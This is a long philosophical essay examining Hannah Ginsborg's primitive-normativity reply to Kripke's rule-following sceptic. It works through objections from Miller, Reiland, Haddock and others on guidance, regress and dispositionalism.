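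The comparison counts against the idea that you are entitled to a judgment only if you could persuade anyone who rejected it, since few judgments would pass that test. Ginsborg's case is in one way even stronger than Williams's, because people really do disagree about ethics, while the child who naturally says "43" is imaginary. But it is weaker in that someone who believes in equal consideration can say a great deal in its favour to people who broadly share her outlook, while someone who finds "42" fitting can add nothing unless she cites a rule.

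It is also unclear how firmly Ginsborg can reject the symmetry. If "42" fits only from the point of view of people with the same dispositions, as Ginsborg says of the "ought" for "green", then the other child's "43" is appropriate from her own point of view, and the symmetry seems to return. Ginsborg could reply that we have to speak from some point of view, and that from ours "43" doesn't fit. This probably answers Kripke's sceptic, who challenges your confidence in your own next answer. But it won't convince a naturalist who wants to know whether there is anything more here than two children with different dispositions.

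### The intelligence tester and the Mersenne primes

Kripke rejects this kind of intuition in a remark about intelligence tests. A tester asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Mathematically sophisticated people know that indefinitely many rules fit these four numbers, so if the tester insists on the one appropriate next number, Kripke says, the proper response is that "no such unique number exists".

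Kripke infers that no number is uniquely appropriate from the fact that many rules fit past use. Ginsborg objects that this follows only if a number can be appropriate solely by conforming to a rule, which Kripke assumes without argument. She concedes that a critic could challenge her alternative, but says this would take a further argument that Kripke doesn't give. This is a fair criticism of Kripke, but it only brings us back to our intuitions about "10".

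She tests those intuitions on a hard case of her own. When she wrote, the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* listed 637 sequences containing 2, 4, 6, 8. One of them gives the nearest neighbours of the Mersenne primes, which are the prime numbers that are one less than a power of two. The first six are 3, 7, 31, 127, 8,191 and 131,071. Their neighbours on either side begin

2, 4, 6, 8, 30, 32, 126, 128, 8190, 8192, 131070.

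(The published paper misprints the last number as "13170"; 2¹⁷ − 1 is 131,071.) Suppose a child answers the tester with "30, 32, 126, 128" and so on. She gives no explanation and may be surprised that he doesn't see the pattern too. At first he thinks she is saying numbers at random. Later he works out the sequence and concludes that she is some kind of mathematical genius.

Ginsborg admits that it would seem absurd to say that this child was not going on as she ought. But she holds that the child isn't going on as she ought in the *primitive* sense, because the child isn't entitled to claim that "30" fits 2, 4, 6, 8 independently of any rule. The child owes the tester an explanation, whereas one who says "10" does not. Ginsborg adds that if the child had no inclination at all to say "10", we could conclude that her mathematical abilities were defective in some way, despite her gifts.

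Most people would probably agree that "30" needs explaining and "10" doesn't, but it is hard to say why on Ginsborg's terms. Just like the child who counts by twos, the gifted child insists on her number, is surprised by the challenge and cites no rule, so her attitude can't be why her answer needs explaining. If it needs explaining because nearly everybody else expects "10", then being entitled to an answer depends on being in the majority, which is not Ginsborg's view. Ginsborg can only repeat that "10" fits and "30" does not.

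The case also suggests that past use doesn't always call for one continuation. If you heard "2, 4, 6, 8, 30, 32, 126, 128" without knowing the rule, probably nothing would strike you as coming next. Ginsborg can accept this, since she needs to claim only that *some* histories call for a particular continuation, including the history of your answers to "plus" questions.

### Whether the sceptic's argument is about knowledge

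In a 2018 paper, *Leaps in the Dark*, Ginsborg gave the claim about entitlement a larger role. She argued there that Kripke's sceptic reaches his conclusion about facts by way of an argument about knowledge, modelled on Descartes's doubt about being awake, with the quaddition hypothesis in place of the dream. Alexander Miller sets out her version in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, where he criticises it:

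1. If you don't know that you meant addition by "+", you don't know that you ought to answer "125" to accord with your previous uses.
2. No evidence you could obtain would justify the claim that you meant addition.
3. So you have no justification for that claim.
4. So you don't know that you meant addition.
5. So you don't know that you ought to answer "125" to accord with your previous uses.
6. To mean something by an expression, you need to know how you ought to use it to accord with your previous uses.
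7. So you don't mean anything by it.

Ginsborg rejects step 1, since on her view what you meant has no bearing on what fits your earlier answers.

She reads the argument this way mainly because the metaphysical reading makes it too weak. If the sceptic shows only that nobody can say what meaning consists in, we can reply that meaning is basic and carry on. She repeats the point in her commentary in *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* by Bangu, Shaw and colleagues (2025), where she says the doubt that threatens meaning is "immediate, everyday, and visceral". Each time you use a word, how do you know that you aren't going wildly astray? In *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024), she argues that her reading is also closer to Wittgenstein.

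Miller defends the standard metaphysical reading, on which the talk of knowledge is only a way of presenting an argument about facts. He denies that "meaning is basic" is an easy reply, because anyone who gives it still has to solve Wright's puzzle of how we can know without evidence what we mean when our later conduct can show that we were wrong. He adds that Ginsborg's version invites an equally easy reply, "I just know that I meant addition." She says that this merely refuses to take the sceptic seriously, as one could with any sceptic. Miller uses an example of Wright's to show that such a reply can be legitimate. If someone doubts that you saw rain yesterday and lets you mention damp ground and newspaper reports but not your memory, you will lose the argument, but only because of that restriction.

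Ginsborg also asks why your inability to justify a belief about what you meant should show that there was no fact about what you meant. Miller replies that the sceptic grants you unlimited access to the evidence, so the sceptic needs to assume only that facts about meaning, like facts about what is funny, could not stay hidden from someone with that access. The sceptic can leave open whether other kinds of fact could stay hidden.

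Miller also has better support in Kripke's text, at least in one passage. Kripke says that the challenge "is not really an epistemological one", and Ginsborg takes him to be describing only its conclusion. But in that passage Kripke says that not even an omniscient God could find out what you meant, and *infers* from this that there was no fact about it. As Miller points out, the remark about God is part of the argument. Such a remark has no obvious place in an argument about the limits of human knowledge. In Bangu and colleagues, Ginsborg answers that Miller relies on Wright's version of the standard reading, in which knowing what you mean still matters. If so, Miller's criticism doesn't support those who think the argument has nothing to do with knowledge.

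### Miller's three problems

Miller also argues that primitive normativity can't answer the sceptic on either reading. His objections concern the past use that a continuation is supposed to fit. Ginsborg requires that we describe this past use without saying what anyone meant. In 2018 she counted as past use your own utterances and all the uses you have observed, including those of your parents and teachers.

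Miller argues that to know that "125" accords with your past use of "+", you would have to know what that use was. He invites his readers to describe, without mentioning meaning, how they have used "+" in the last 24 hours. Hardly anyone could, and it would be harder still to list everything they have heard others say. Miller doubts that speakers even have beliefs about their past use when it is described in this way. They do have beliefs about it when they can mention meaning. Miller, for example, believes that he meant addition by "+" in the past, and he assumes that his parents and teachers did too.

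Suppose two ordinary English speakers, Smith and Jones, have different histories of use, and someone asks each of them for 68 plus 57. Unlike Kripke's Smith, this Smith carries correctly when adding.

- (a) Both Smith and Jones ought to answer "125".
- (b) What each ought to answer depends on what primitively accords with that speaker's past use of "+".
- (c) Smith and Jones have different histories of past use.

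Ginsborg accepts (a) and (b), and (c) is very likely true of any two people. Miller asks how all three can be true. If the right answer depends on the history, and the histories differ, perhaps radically, why should the right answers be the same?

**Errors.** Miller thinks that Ginsborg's examples hide the difficulty, because the numbers her child has recited happen to follow the add-two rule perfectly. A real child's history is just as likely to look like this:

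2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, …, 40

Miller thinks "42" is unlikely to accord with the series that includes the "15", given that Ginsborg wants "42" to be what accords with the series without it. We could ignore the "15" as a mistake, but Miller says it is a mistake because it fails to accord with "add two" as people ordinarily understand it. If we ignore it for that reason, we are again relying on accord with meaning.

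Ginsborg can't count only those past uses that accord with what the word means, although this is the obvious way to deal with all three problems. With that restriction, Smith and Jones would have relevantly similar histories, the "15" would no longer count, and each speaker would have a belief about the history in question. But if you had to know what "+" meant to pick out the uses that count, you couldn't know that "125" fits them without knowing what you meant, and step 1 of the sceptic's argument would be true after all. Her analysis of meaning would also become circular, since it explains meaning by what speakers find appropriate to their previous uses.

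### Replies open to Ginsborg

In her 2025 commentary, Ginsborg cites Miller's chapter but defends only her reading of Kripke against it. Most of what follows is therefore a defence she could give, drawing on her work.

Her 2011 paper does contain the start of a reply about memory. The child who counts by twos, she says, could confidently go on with "42" even if she did not remember having heard it after "40". She sees what comes next without reviewing the earlier numbers. Similarly, someone who has heard a song many times may wince when a performer ends it on the wrong note, even if they can't write down the notes or sing the song through. Past hearings explain why the note jars, but the listener doesn't recall them at the time. Perhaps speakers hear "125" as fitting in the same way.

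Miller could answer that this explains a feeling and not knowledge. Past use might cause you to find "125" fitting without your knowing anything about how it relates to past use. It is fair to ask how you could know this, and the song example helps to explain it. You can be sure how a song ends and be wrong because you have confused it with another one. If somebody plays you the recording, you will accept that you were wrong. So what you heard before determines whether your sense of the ending is correct, even though you didn't infer the ending from it. We ordinarily count people as knowing how a familiar song goes if they are usually right and have no reason to think they are confused.

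We can check this for "plus" with an example from James Shaw's replies in the same symposium. Suppose you learn that a recent brain injury has made you confuse "+" with "×", even in memory, and that your past answers to "+" questions were products. Shaw concludes that 3,876 is the answer that accords with what you meant, and that you should stop believing you meant addition in the past. Ginsborg could say that you should stop believing that "125" fits your past *answers*, whatever you meant by them. If so, your confidence depends on your past use being roughly what you think it was. Shaw suspects that relying on memory in this way conflicts with her statement that we need not appeal to anything to justify "125". She could reply that relying on memory differs from appealing to it, just as you rely on your eyes all day without citing them as evidence.

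The problem about Smith and Jones has a simpler solution. An answer can depend on a history even if different histories sometimes lead to the same answer. For example, if one child has counted by twos from 2 to 40 and another from 20 to 40, "42" fits both series. So (a), (b) and (c) are consistent.

Miller could still ask why so many different histories all call for "125". Ginsborg can reply that nearly all the answers in them are sums. She is entitled to this description because whether an answer is a sum doesn't depend on what anybody means by "plus". But if nobody in these histories has added a number as large as 57, those sums are also quums, and she has to explain why the histories call for the next sum and not the next quum. Here she has to fall back on the intuition that "125" fits. The reply therefore shows that differences between speakers create no new difficulty for her, but it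 doesn't solve the original one.

The objection about the "15" relies partly on the same assumption, that "42" can't fit both the clean series and the flawed one. It seems to fit both. Most people who heard the flawed series would notice the "15", take it for a slip and expect "42" at the end. Miller thinks that calling it a slip brings back meaning, but Ginsborg can set the "15" aside without appealing to meaning. "15" doesn't fit the numbers up to 14, just as "43" doesn't fit the numbers up to 40, and one can hear this without knowing what rule the child is following or whether she is following one. Ginsborg distinguishes not fitting from being mistaken, so she can say that the next number should fit the series as a whole, in which the "15" stands out.

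Her broad definition of previous use helps here too, although it worsens the problem about memory. A child's early answers may be full of errors, but the child has also heard teachers and parents, who usually get simple sums right. Against that background, a few wrong answers stand out as the "15" does.

This reply stops working as errors become more frequent or systematic. If every fifth number were odd, we might not be able to say what came next, and there is no sharp point at which the series stops calling for "42". Primitive appropriateness would then be vague. This is not a serious objection, because it is also vague how much error is compatible with meaning addition. The reply doesn't help with the speaker who never carries, since none of her answers stands out from the others.

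Shaw's solution to the sceptic suggests a more informative answer. He holds that you meant addition because giving the sum is the most regular continuation of your past answers, counting only the clearly good ones. Ginsborg could likewise say that the fitting continuation is the most regular one. This would explain why different histories lead to the same answer, why the "15" doesn't count for much, and why the child with the Mersenne primes owes an explanation. The speaker could sense which answer fits without thinking about regularity, just as a listener can hear a wrong note without knowing music theory.

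But Ginsborg would probably refuse. In the symposium she argues that people can grasp regularity only if they can already recognise how a pattern ought to continue, as she had argued against Lewis about sameness. Regularity also wouldn't settle the dispute with the child who says "43". Oskari Kuusela, another commentator in Bangu and colleagues, objects to Shaw that what counts as doing the same depends on the rule in question. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1,004 after 1,000, protests that he *did* go on in the same way, and the child who says "43" could say that too.

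## Whether a speaker's understanding guides her use

A child may find "42" fitting after "40" without being able to say why, but an adult who answers "125" when asked for 68 plus 57 can usually explain that she was adding. Many readers of Kripke accept this explanation. They think that she understands "plus" to mean addition, and that this understanding guided her to "125" and justifies her answer. Ginsborg thinks that people can mean things by their words without such guidance.

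### What the requirement demands

Ginsborg collects several passages in which Kripke requires that a speaker's understanding guide her use. He supposes that when he computes 68 plus 57 he follows "directions I previously gave myself", and says that whatever fact makes it true that he meant addition must somehow contain those directions. On his view, this fact should "tell me what I ought to do in each new instance", which a disposition cannot do.

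Under what Reiland calls the Guidance constraint, an account of what a word means for you must explain both how that meaning guides your use of the word and how it makes your use rational from your own point of view. Both demands rest on the usual view that people speak intentionally. If you say "125" on purpose, in answer to a question you understood, your understanding presumably contributed to your answer.

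José Zalabardo builds the requirement into the first premise of the sceptic's argument. As Miller formulates it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, the fact that constitutes my meaning addition must be one that I can consciously engage with in a way that can justify my answers. Because the engagement must be conscious, a structure in my brain that reliably produced sums would not meet this condition, even if it caused every answer I gave. Zalabardo offers the argument as a reconstruction of Kripke's and does not advance it as his own.

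In 1989 Boghossian held that following any rule involves an intentional attempt to conform to it. In later work, which Reiland describes, he says that you follow a rule only if you accept it and your acceptance both explains what you do and makes it rational. The rule must also settle whether what you do is correct. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, illustrates a model of this kind with castling in chess. A beginner who has never heard of castling never castles, so she never breaks the rule for it. But she isn't following the rule, because it plays no part in her reasons for moving as she does.

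### Why Ginsborg rejects it

Ginsborg first objects that guidance is not part of our ordinary idea of meaning. She thinks it is already the beginning of a philosophical theory, so Kripke begs the question when he requires the dispositionalist to account for it. The objection is fair against Kripke's talk of directions but less clearly so against Reiland's version. "I said it because you asked me to add" is an ordinary remark, and a speaker who makes it seems to give both a cause and a reason.

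Her other complaint is that guidance leads to a regress, a point she credits to Wittgenstein. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that in order to use "plus" with understanding, you need something that tells you what to say.
2. It can tell you this only if you understand it. An inner note that reads "give the sum" is no help to someone who doesn't know what "sum" means.
3. So you need something else that tells you how to take the note, and you must understand that too.
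4. There is no end to this, so you never get as far as understanding "plus".

Kripke seems to accept this consequence on the sceptic's behalf, since the retreat from "plus" to "count" depends on it. Ginsborg thinks that anyone who hopes to explain meaning has good reason to reject step 1.

Step 1 is a claim about every word, so the argument shows only that speakers must use *some* words without an instruction, not that they use all words that way. In Ginsborg's own example, a speaker stipulates that a sign means quaddition and then consults her memory of that decision when she uses the sign. The regress doesn't arise in this case as long as she understands the words of the stipulation in some other way.

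On her account, no instruction guides a speaker's use of words like "plus". Nature and training produce the response, a sense that it fits accompanies it, and meaning consists in the two together. A commuter's habit of catching the 8.15 consists largely in her regularly catching it, so she can't consult the habit to find out which train to catch. Similarly, meaning addition can't be something the speaker consults before she says "125".

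Boghossian, whom Reiland cites, thinks that what a word means for us obviously explains how we are disposed to use it, so the dispositions can't explain the meaning. Ginsborg can accept part of this. People say that a glass broke because it was fragile, although its fragility is just its tendency to break, and she can say in the same sense that the adult answered "125" because she meant addition. But a glass has no reasons, so this kind of explanation won't satisfy someone who thinks that meaning gives the adult a *reason* for her answer.

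Ginsborg keeps only a weaker requirement, on which a speaker has to regard her answer as appropriate but not as justified.

Jason Bridges argues that this gives up Kripke's actual objection. He thinks Kripke's complaint about normativity is essentially about guidance, and that without guidance it no longer counts against non-reductionism, since a non-reductionist can easily say that some uses are correct and others aren't. Ginsborg replies in a footnote to *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* that the objection was never aimed at non-reductionism. Bridges probably has the better reading of Kripke, who wanted to know how *any* state of a person could contain directions for new cases. But reading Kripke correctly doesn't show that his demand is reasonable.

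### Getting from a rule to a particular case

The sceptic asks how you can tell which rule you used to follow. Wright describes a second regress that would arise even if that question were answered. It concerns how you can tell what a rule you fully grasp requires of you now.

Suppose you are playing chess and wonder whether you may castle. Under the rule, roughly, you may if your king and rook haven't moved, the squares between them are empty, and your opponent isn't attacking the king or any of those squares. You check the board, remember the game so far, and conclude that you may. This seems to be reasoning of the form "if P, then you may; P; so you may".

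But drawing a conclusion also seems to involve following a rule, in this case the rule that lets you infer B from A and "if A then B". If following any rule involves reasoning from it, you need a second piece of reasoning that takes this rule as a premise and concludes that you may draw the first conclusion. That reasoning needs a third, and so on. Each piece has a different conclusion, so you can't do them all at once, and you would have to finish infinitely many before you could castle in chess.

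Checking the board raises a separate problem. If every rational judgment comes from following a rule, your judgment that the squares are empty does too. Applying that rule requires an earlier judgment, which must come from following another rule, and so on.

Wright applies the same thought to language. If the rule for "pain" were "If in pain, then assent to 'I am in pain'", only someone who could already recognise that she was in pain could follow it, so a child would need the concept before she learned the word. This is St Augustine's picture of a child who can already think and only lacks the words. Wittgenstein opens the *Philosophical Investigations* with this picture, and Wright calls the rest of the book a "journey of recoil" from it. Ginsborg made a similar observation about the child who sorts green objects without yet having the concept green.

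The regress about reasoning depends on three assumptions: that Boghossian's model describes what it is to follow a rule, that applying a rule always involves inference, and that inference is a way of following rules. Boghossian tentatively suggests giving up the second. Wright finds that too difficult, because someone who follows a general rule through a series of cases must somehow work out what it requires in each one. He thinks it more plausible that inference doesn't always involve following a rule. He admits that this leaves the problem about checking the board unsolved, and that it doesn't explain what makes inferences rational when they don't involve following a rule.

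Ginsborg's view suggests a different solution, at least for basic cases. The counting child doesn't accept a rule and then apply it to "40", so she doesn't need to make an inference or check a condition.

Ginsborg gives up Boghossian's demand that the rule make the step rational. Boghossian rejects a purely dispositional account of accepting a rule because dispositions can't make the step rational from the subject's own point of view. Ginsborg's speaker does have a point of view on her answer, since she finds it fitting. According to Reiland, Lauer objects that this isn't enough, because from the inside the speaker simply has a response she can't explain or justify any further, and understanding a word doesn't seem to be like that.

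Lauer's objection has some force for adults, but less than it seems to. Reiland reports that Boghossian in the end sees no option but to treat rule-following as primitive, so his rule-follower also reaches a point where she can't explain her step any further. The disagreement is about how much she can explain before that point.

### Haddock's worry about the regress

Haddock disputes Ginsborg's claim that primitive normativity avoids the sceptical regress. One of his worries, which Reiland also attributes to Ben Sorgiovanni, is that the sceptic can repeat his question about the speaker's attitude. In Reiland's version, which uses "correct" for what Ginsborg usually calls primitively appropriate, the sceptic asks whether the speaker takes her answer to be correct or "quorrect". To take an answer to be quorrect is to take it to be correct until some time *t* and not correct after that.

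1. You mean addition by "plus" only if you take your answers to be correct.
2. So there must be a fact that makes it true that you take them to be correct and not quorrect.
3. If *t* is still in the future, everything you have said and done so far fits both descriptions.
4. So the sceptic can ask for this fact, just as he asked for the fact that you meant addition.

If Ginsborg answered that you are disposed to apply the thought "correct" in a certain way, and find it fitting to do so, the sceptic could ask the same question about that further sense of fit.

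This regress is different from the one about instructions. The adult's sense that "125" is fitting isn't an instruction to say it, so she doesn't have to interpret anything before she speaks. Ginsborg therefore avoids the regress she set out to avoid, but the sceptic is now asking what gives the attitude its normative content.

Reiland says that Ginsborg needs more support for her reply that the concept of appropriateness is a special case. He suggests that she might treat the concept as innate and give an evolutionary explanation of why we have it. But natural selection has only worked on what our ancestors did, and their behaviour also fits "quorrect" if *t* is in the future. An evolutionary explanation could show why people have some such concept, though it's hard to see how it would rule out "quorrect". Ginsborg may have to say that the content of this one concept, appropriateness, is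 basic.

Although the attitude comes too late to guide an answer, it might still justify that answer. Reiland points out two ways to understand the attitude, both of which Haddock and Sultanescu discuss. On the first, the speaker detects that her answer is appropriate, as she might notice that a picture is straight. Her attitude could then be true or false, and it might give her some justification, just as seeing the picture does. On the second, her taking the answer to be appropriate makes it appropriate. The attitude then can't justify anything, because whatever answer she took to be appropriate would be appropriate.

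Ginsborg's claim that an unwitting quadder is wrong to find "5" appropriate fits only the first reading. On that reading, I think Ginsborg could accept that the adult's answer is justified while denying that anything guided the adult to it. Reiland's constraint combines the demands for justification and guidance, but the regress of instructions is a problem only for guidance.

### Keeping guidance without instructions

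Miller concludes that Ginsborg "erroneously rejects" the idea that a speaker's understanding of an expression guides her use of it. As Reiland describes it, Miller's general view of rule-following offers a way to keep guidance and stop the regress of interpretations. Wittgenstein says that when he obeys a rule, he obeys it "blindly". Miller takes this to mean that he follows the rule without relying on an interpretation, not that he has no intention to follow it. For example, someone who intends to answer every email as soon as it arrives sees a new email and answers it without having to infer anything. Her intention leads her to answer, and custom, practice and training sustain the connection between intention and action.

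Critics say this turns following a rule into a merely causal process. Miller thinks the worry is about causes that work in the wrong way, as they would if the intention made her so nervous that her hand slipped and hit "reply". Appealing to custom and training is supposed to exclude such cases. Reiland isn't satisfied, because he thinks the critics' point is that she takes her intention and the email's arrival to *support* answering it, and a reliable cause doesn't capture that.

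Applied to "plus", Miller's view would be that the adult intends to use the word for addition and that this intention leads her to "125" without any instruction in between. If so, the regress that Ginsborg describes refutes only the idea that guidance always requires a message that the speaker has to decode. But Ginsborg wants to know what makes the adult's intention an intention to *add*. Miller can stop the regress here because he doesn't try to explain meaning in terms of something more basic. His kind of guidance doesn't help someone who shares Ginsborg's aim, because it presupposes the meaning she wants to explain.

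Reiland proposes that a word gets its meaning from a public language and that each speaker has a mental state of competence that guides her in using the word. He sees no problem in thinking of this guidance as inference, provided we may take for granted that people have thoughts and draw conclusions. It is reasonable to explain meaning and guidance separately in this way, but whether doing so solves the problem about guidance depends on what we say about thought.

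One could also drop Zalabardo's requirement that the speaker engage *consciously* with what guides her. Philosophers such as Michael Dummett and Gareth Evans have credited speakers with tacit knowledge of principles about their language, because this seems to best explain what they can do. A principle the adult knows tacitly might guide her to "125" although she never thinks about it. Ginsborg would presumably reply, as she does about rules in the child's cognitive system, that a principle the adult has no access to can't be *her* basis for thinking that she ought to say "125". Defenders of tacit knowledge would have to show that the principle belongs to her in some stronger sense.

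Justification may not require access either. Ginsborg notes that Zalabardo and Miller have both suggested that Kripke's requirement might be understood this way. A speaker's answer might be justified because she reliably gives sums, whether or not she can say anything in its defence. But then a parrot that reliably says "green" to green things would also be justified. The requirement becomes easier to meet, but it no longer distinguishes speakers from parrots, as it was supposed to.

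### Lying and changing what a word means

The best argument for guidance comes from people who misuse words on purpose. In an example from Olivia Sultanescu that Reiland discusses, a speaker sees what she takes to be a table and, in order to deceive someone, says that it is an artwork. Unknown to her, it really is an artwork. Sultanescu thinks the speaker made no mistake, but that Ginsborg has to say she did, since "artwork" isn't what the speaker was disposed to find appropriate to the thing she saw.

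Reiland thinks the case is more complicated, and that the speaker may have used the word wrongly and still said something true. He also argues that the liar chooses "artwork" *because* of what it means. She isn't acting on her disposition to say "artwork" when she sees artworks, so Ginsborg has to explain what gives the word its ordinary meaning when the liar uses it. Reiland concludes that Ginsborg's view is really about conceptual thought and activities like continuing a series, where deliberate misuse is impossible.

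This seems too quick. Ginsborg says that a speaker means something by a word if she has a certain disposition and attitude, and the liar doesn't lose these when she lies. The liar knows that "artwork" fits artworks, and she uses this knowledge to mislead. We can accept that this knowledge guides her choice of word here and still deny that such knowledge guided her when she first learned to call things artworks. But Ginsborg would then have to qualify her statement that she "wholeheartedly rejects the idea that meaning guides or justifies use".

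Another of Reiland's cases is harder for Ginsborg. A speaker looks at a convincing imitation of a table and decides to use "table" for imitations as well from now on. She says "This is a table" and finds it fitting. A second speaker, who has been fooled by the imitation, says the same thing and also finds it fitting. The two speakers have different intentions, but neither of the two conditions in Ginsborg's analysis includes intentions. Ginsborg can treat the first speaker's decision as a stipulation, which her analysis was never meant to cover. That is a good answer for the first speaker, but in giving it Ginsborg concedes that an intention to use a word in a certain way can settle what an adult means by it.

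### The adult who cites addition

Suppose somebody asks an adult for 68 plus 57, and she immediately says "125". When asked why, she says that she was adding. She could have said that 68 and 57 make 125, but Kripke's sceptic already accepts that. Her remark about adding matters because it shows how she understood the word "plus".

On Zalabardo's version of the requirement, the speaker must be citing the fact that made it true that she meant addition. It doesn't matter that she answered quickly, because she only has to be able to engage with this fact. On Boghossian's original model, she is stating the rule she accepted, and her acceptance of it both caused her answer and gave her a reason for it. Any reasoning was too fast to notice, and Wright allows that such reasoning may be unreflective.

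On Miller's view, the adult means just what she says. She understood "plus" as addition, and this understanding need not rest on anything more basic. His view has an advantage here, because people explain their answers by talking about adding, not by saying that "125" fits the answers they have given so far.

Ginsborg can accept the adult's remark as true and useful. The adult can justify her answer by a rule, as can a child who learned to count by twos through addition problems. But for Ginsborg the adult was adding *in virtue of* being disposed to give sums and finding them fitting. A listener learns from the remark that she was adding, rather than multiplying or guessing, but it doesn't name an earlier state that guided her answer. The rule can justify "125" only because she could already recognise particular answers as fitting.

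We can compare this with a game in which someone tells the adult to use "plus" for quaddition until lunchtime. When asked for 68 plus 57, she says "5" and explains that those are the rules of the game. The rules she cites did guide her. She may have had to remind herself of them, and she could have forgotten them and said "125" out of habit. When she simply adds, she doesn't usually need to remind herself what "plus" means, and if she did, we would wonder whether she had fully learned the word.

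The comparison supports Ginsborg against Kripke's talk of directions, but it doesn't refute Miller, who agrees that the adult consults nothing but thinks her understanding leads her to "125". Miller and Ginsborg can both accept that she gave that answer because she was adding, and that she can't give the sceptic a deeper reason. Miller thinks she finds "125" fitting because she understands "plus", whereas Ginsborg thinks finding such answers fitting is part of understanding "plus".

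## Whether the account stays between its two rivals

Ginsborg takes the disposition to give sums from the reductive dispositionalist and the "ought" from the non-reductionist. Miller argues that this combination threatens to collapse into either full-blown non-reductionism or reductive dispositionalism, and that there is no reason to accept it over non-reductionist views such as Stroud's and McDowell's.

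Ginsborg's account threatens to collapse into one of its rivals once we ask what goes on in the counting child when she takes "42" to be appropriate. Perhaps the child thinks that "42" is what she ought to say. But that thought has content, and the sceptic doubts the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words. If Ginsborg replies that the thought simply has the content it has, she seems to be answering him as a non-reductionist would. Or perhaps the child only has a certain feeling as she says "42". Ginsborg then takes no content for granted, but she has added only a sensation to the disposition, and a sensation doesn't make any answer the one the child ought to give.

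### If the child has a thought about her answer

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg accepts that her account assumes, without explaining, that the child can entertain a concept of normative fit, which we might express with "ought" or "appropriate". She calls the child's attitude sui generis, meaning that we can't reduce it to anything else. She concedes that her approach therefore "falls short of a fully general account of intentional content".

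So Ginsborg is a non-reductionist about one attitude. Whether this makes her a non-reductionist about meaning depends on the attitude's content. If the child had to think that "42" accords with a rule, or that "green" is true of the spoon, Ginsborg would be assuming the facts she wants to explain. But the child only has to think "this is the thing to say here", which requires much less. Boghossian also accepts irreducible facts in one place but not another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it implausible that facts about the meanings of words are irreducible, but holds that facts about the contents of thoughts are. He thereby takes for granted the content of every thought that people express in words, including thoughts about addition. Ginsborg takes for granted only the thought that a response is appropriate, which is the same whether a child is counting or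 sorting spoons.

Because the attitude is always the same, it can't explain the difference between meaning addition and meaning green by a word. On Ginsborg's account, that difference lies entirely in what the speaker is disposed to say. Her account therefore needs fewer basic facts than non-reductionism, which seems to need a separate one for every meaning. But it also makes her a dispositionalist about *which* thing a speaker means, and a non-reductionist only about what makes it true that the speaker means anything at all. Her view may be more likely to face the problems of both rivals than to turn into one of them.

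The account relies on the child's dispositions even more than this suggests, because they partly determine the content of her attitude. Suppose she says "42" in a squeaky voice and finds what she has just done fitting. She might find the number fitting, or the squeak. Ginsborg allows a response to be appropriate without being appropriate in any specified respect, so the child's thought needn't settle which. To settle it, we would look at her dispositions. If she would find "42" just as fitting in a low voice and "43" out of place in any voice, then she finds the number fitting.

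### Asking what "appropriate" means

Kripke had already applied his argument to the word "similar", using a rival he called "quimilar", and a sceptic can do the same with "appropriate". More generally, as the encyclopedia reports, Boghossian points out that the sceptical argument relies only on features of content, not on features of the things that have it, so it should work against thoughts as well as words. The sceptic can therefore suggest that the child thinks "42" is quappropriate.

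One of Ginsborg's replies is that the child never adopted a rule to go on appropriately. This answers the sceptic's challenge to the child's saying "42", but not to her present thought that "42" is appropriate. The sceptic can still ask what makes that the content of her thought.

In *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, Thornton (2021) raises a different doubt about this reply. Ginsborg had objected to Lewis that a child who notices that she is going on in the same way still needs to grasp that the situation calls for going on in the same way. Thornton thinks this objection applies equally to fit, since a rule could require a move that doesn't fit the earlier ones. For example, in a party game where each player has to say a word unconnected with the last, a player who noticed that "butter" fits "bread" would also need to know that fitting words lose.

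Ginsborg can answer that in this game an unconnected word is the fitting one. By "fitting" she means what one ought to say, given what has gone before, and nobody needs a further rule requiring them to say what they ought to say. The answer is good, but it means that she can't explain fit in terms of resemblance, familiarity or smoothness, and that the child's thought has to be normative from the start.

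Ginsborg's other reply is that our grasp of "appropriate" doesn't seem to depend on an ability to go on from past uses of the word. Nobody learns it from samples, the way children learn "green" from green things. But this concerns how people come to have the concept, whereas the sceptic asks what makes it that concept rather than another. If an animal were born with the concept of danger, the sceptic could still ask what makes its thought about a snake the thought that the snake is dangerous rather than dangerous-until-Tuesday.

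A better version of the reply is that a basic grasp of "appropriate" would be less mysterious than a basic grasp of addition. Kripke found it mysterious that a finite state of mind could settle the answers to infinitely many addition problems, but grasping "appropriate" doesn't by itself give anyone the answer to any problem. Someone can understand what it is for a word to be the right thing to say without knowing what to say in Finnish. On Ginsborg's view, past use determines what is appropriate on a given occasion, and a speaker's dispositions determine what she takes to be appropriate, so the concept itself doesn't have to determine either. The sceptic can still invent rivals to the concept, as he does in Haddock's objection.

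Ginsborg might also deny that the attitude involves a concept. Someone who believes that it is raining normally does so without applying the concept of truth to anything. Likewise, taking "42" to be fitting might be a way of saying "42" rather than a further judgment about it, and the sceptic would then have no predicate to reinterpret. Ginsborg sometimes suggests this, as when she says that a speaker takes her response to be appropriate *in* giving it. But she also says that the speaker has the concept of appropriateness. If she dropped that claim, she would have to explain how the child's way of saying "42" differs from a parrot's without appealing to what the child thinks.

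### What the parrot lacks

The trained parrot and the child who sorts green things have similar dispositions, and on Ginsborg's account the child's sense of fit doesn't explain why she says "green". So we can't find the difference between them in the words they say.

Ginsborg's sense of fit is unlikely to be a feeling. If you say "green" aloud forty times, it begins to sound like a mere noise. If somebody then asks you the colour of the lawn, you will say "green" and mean green by it, but without the usual feeling that the word belongs there. People can therefore mean things by their words when the feeling is missing, so if the sense of fit were a feeling, Ginsborg's account would be false as well as unstable.

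Even after the forty repetitions, you would reject "blue" if we suggested it and stand by "green". This is closer to what Ginsborg has in mind, but a reductive dispositionalist will say that standing by a word is another disposition. He can add as many more as he likes, such as the child's dispositions to repeat her answer when someone challenges it, take it back after a closer look, correct her little brother, and say "43" on purpose and giggle. Ginsborg then has to choose among three answers about a parrot that did all of this.

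- The parrot would thereby take its answers to be appropriate. Then the attitude consists in complicated behaviour, and the account has become a sophisticated kind of dispositionalism.
- The parrot might still lack the attitude, and nothing it did could count for or against this. Then we could never tell whether a child means anything by her words, which is hard to accept.
- The behaviour is good evidence of the attitude but isn't the same thing as the attitude, much as wincing is evidence of pain.

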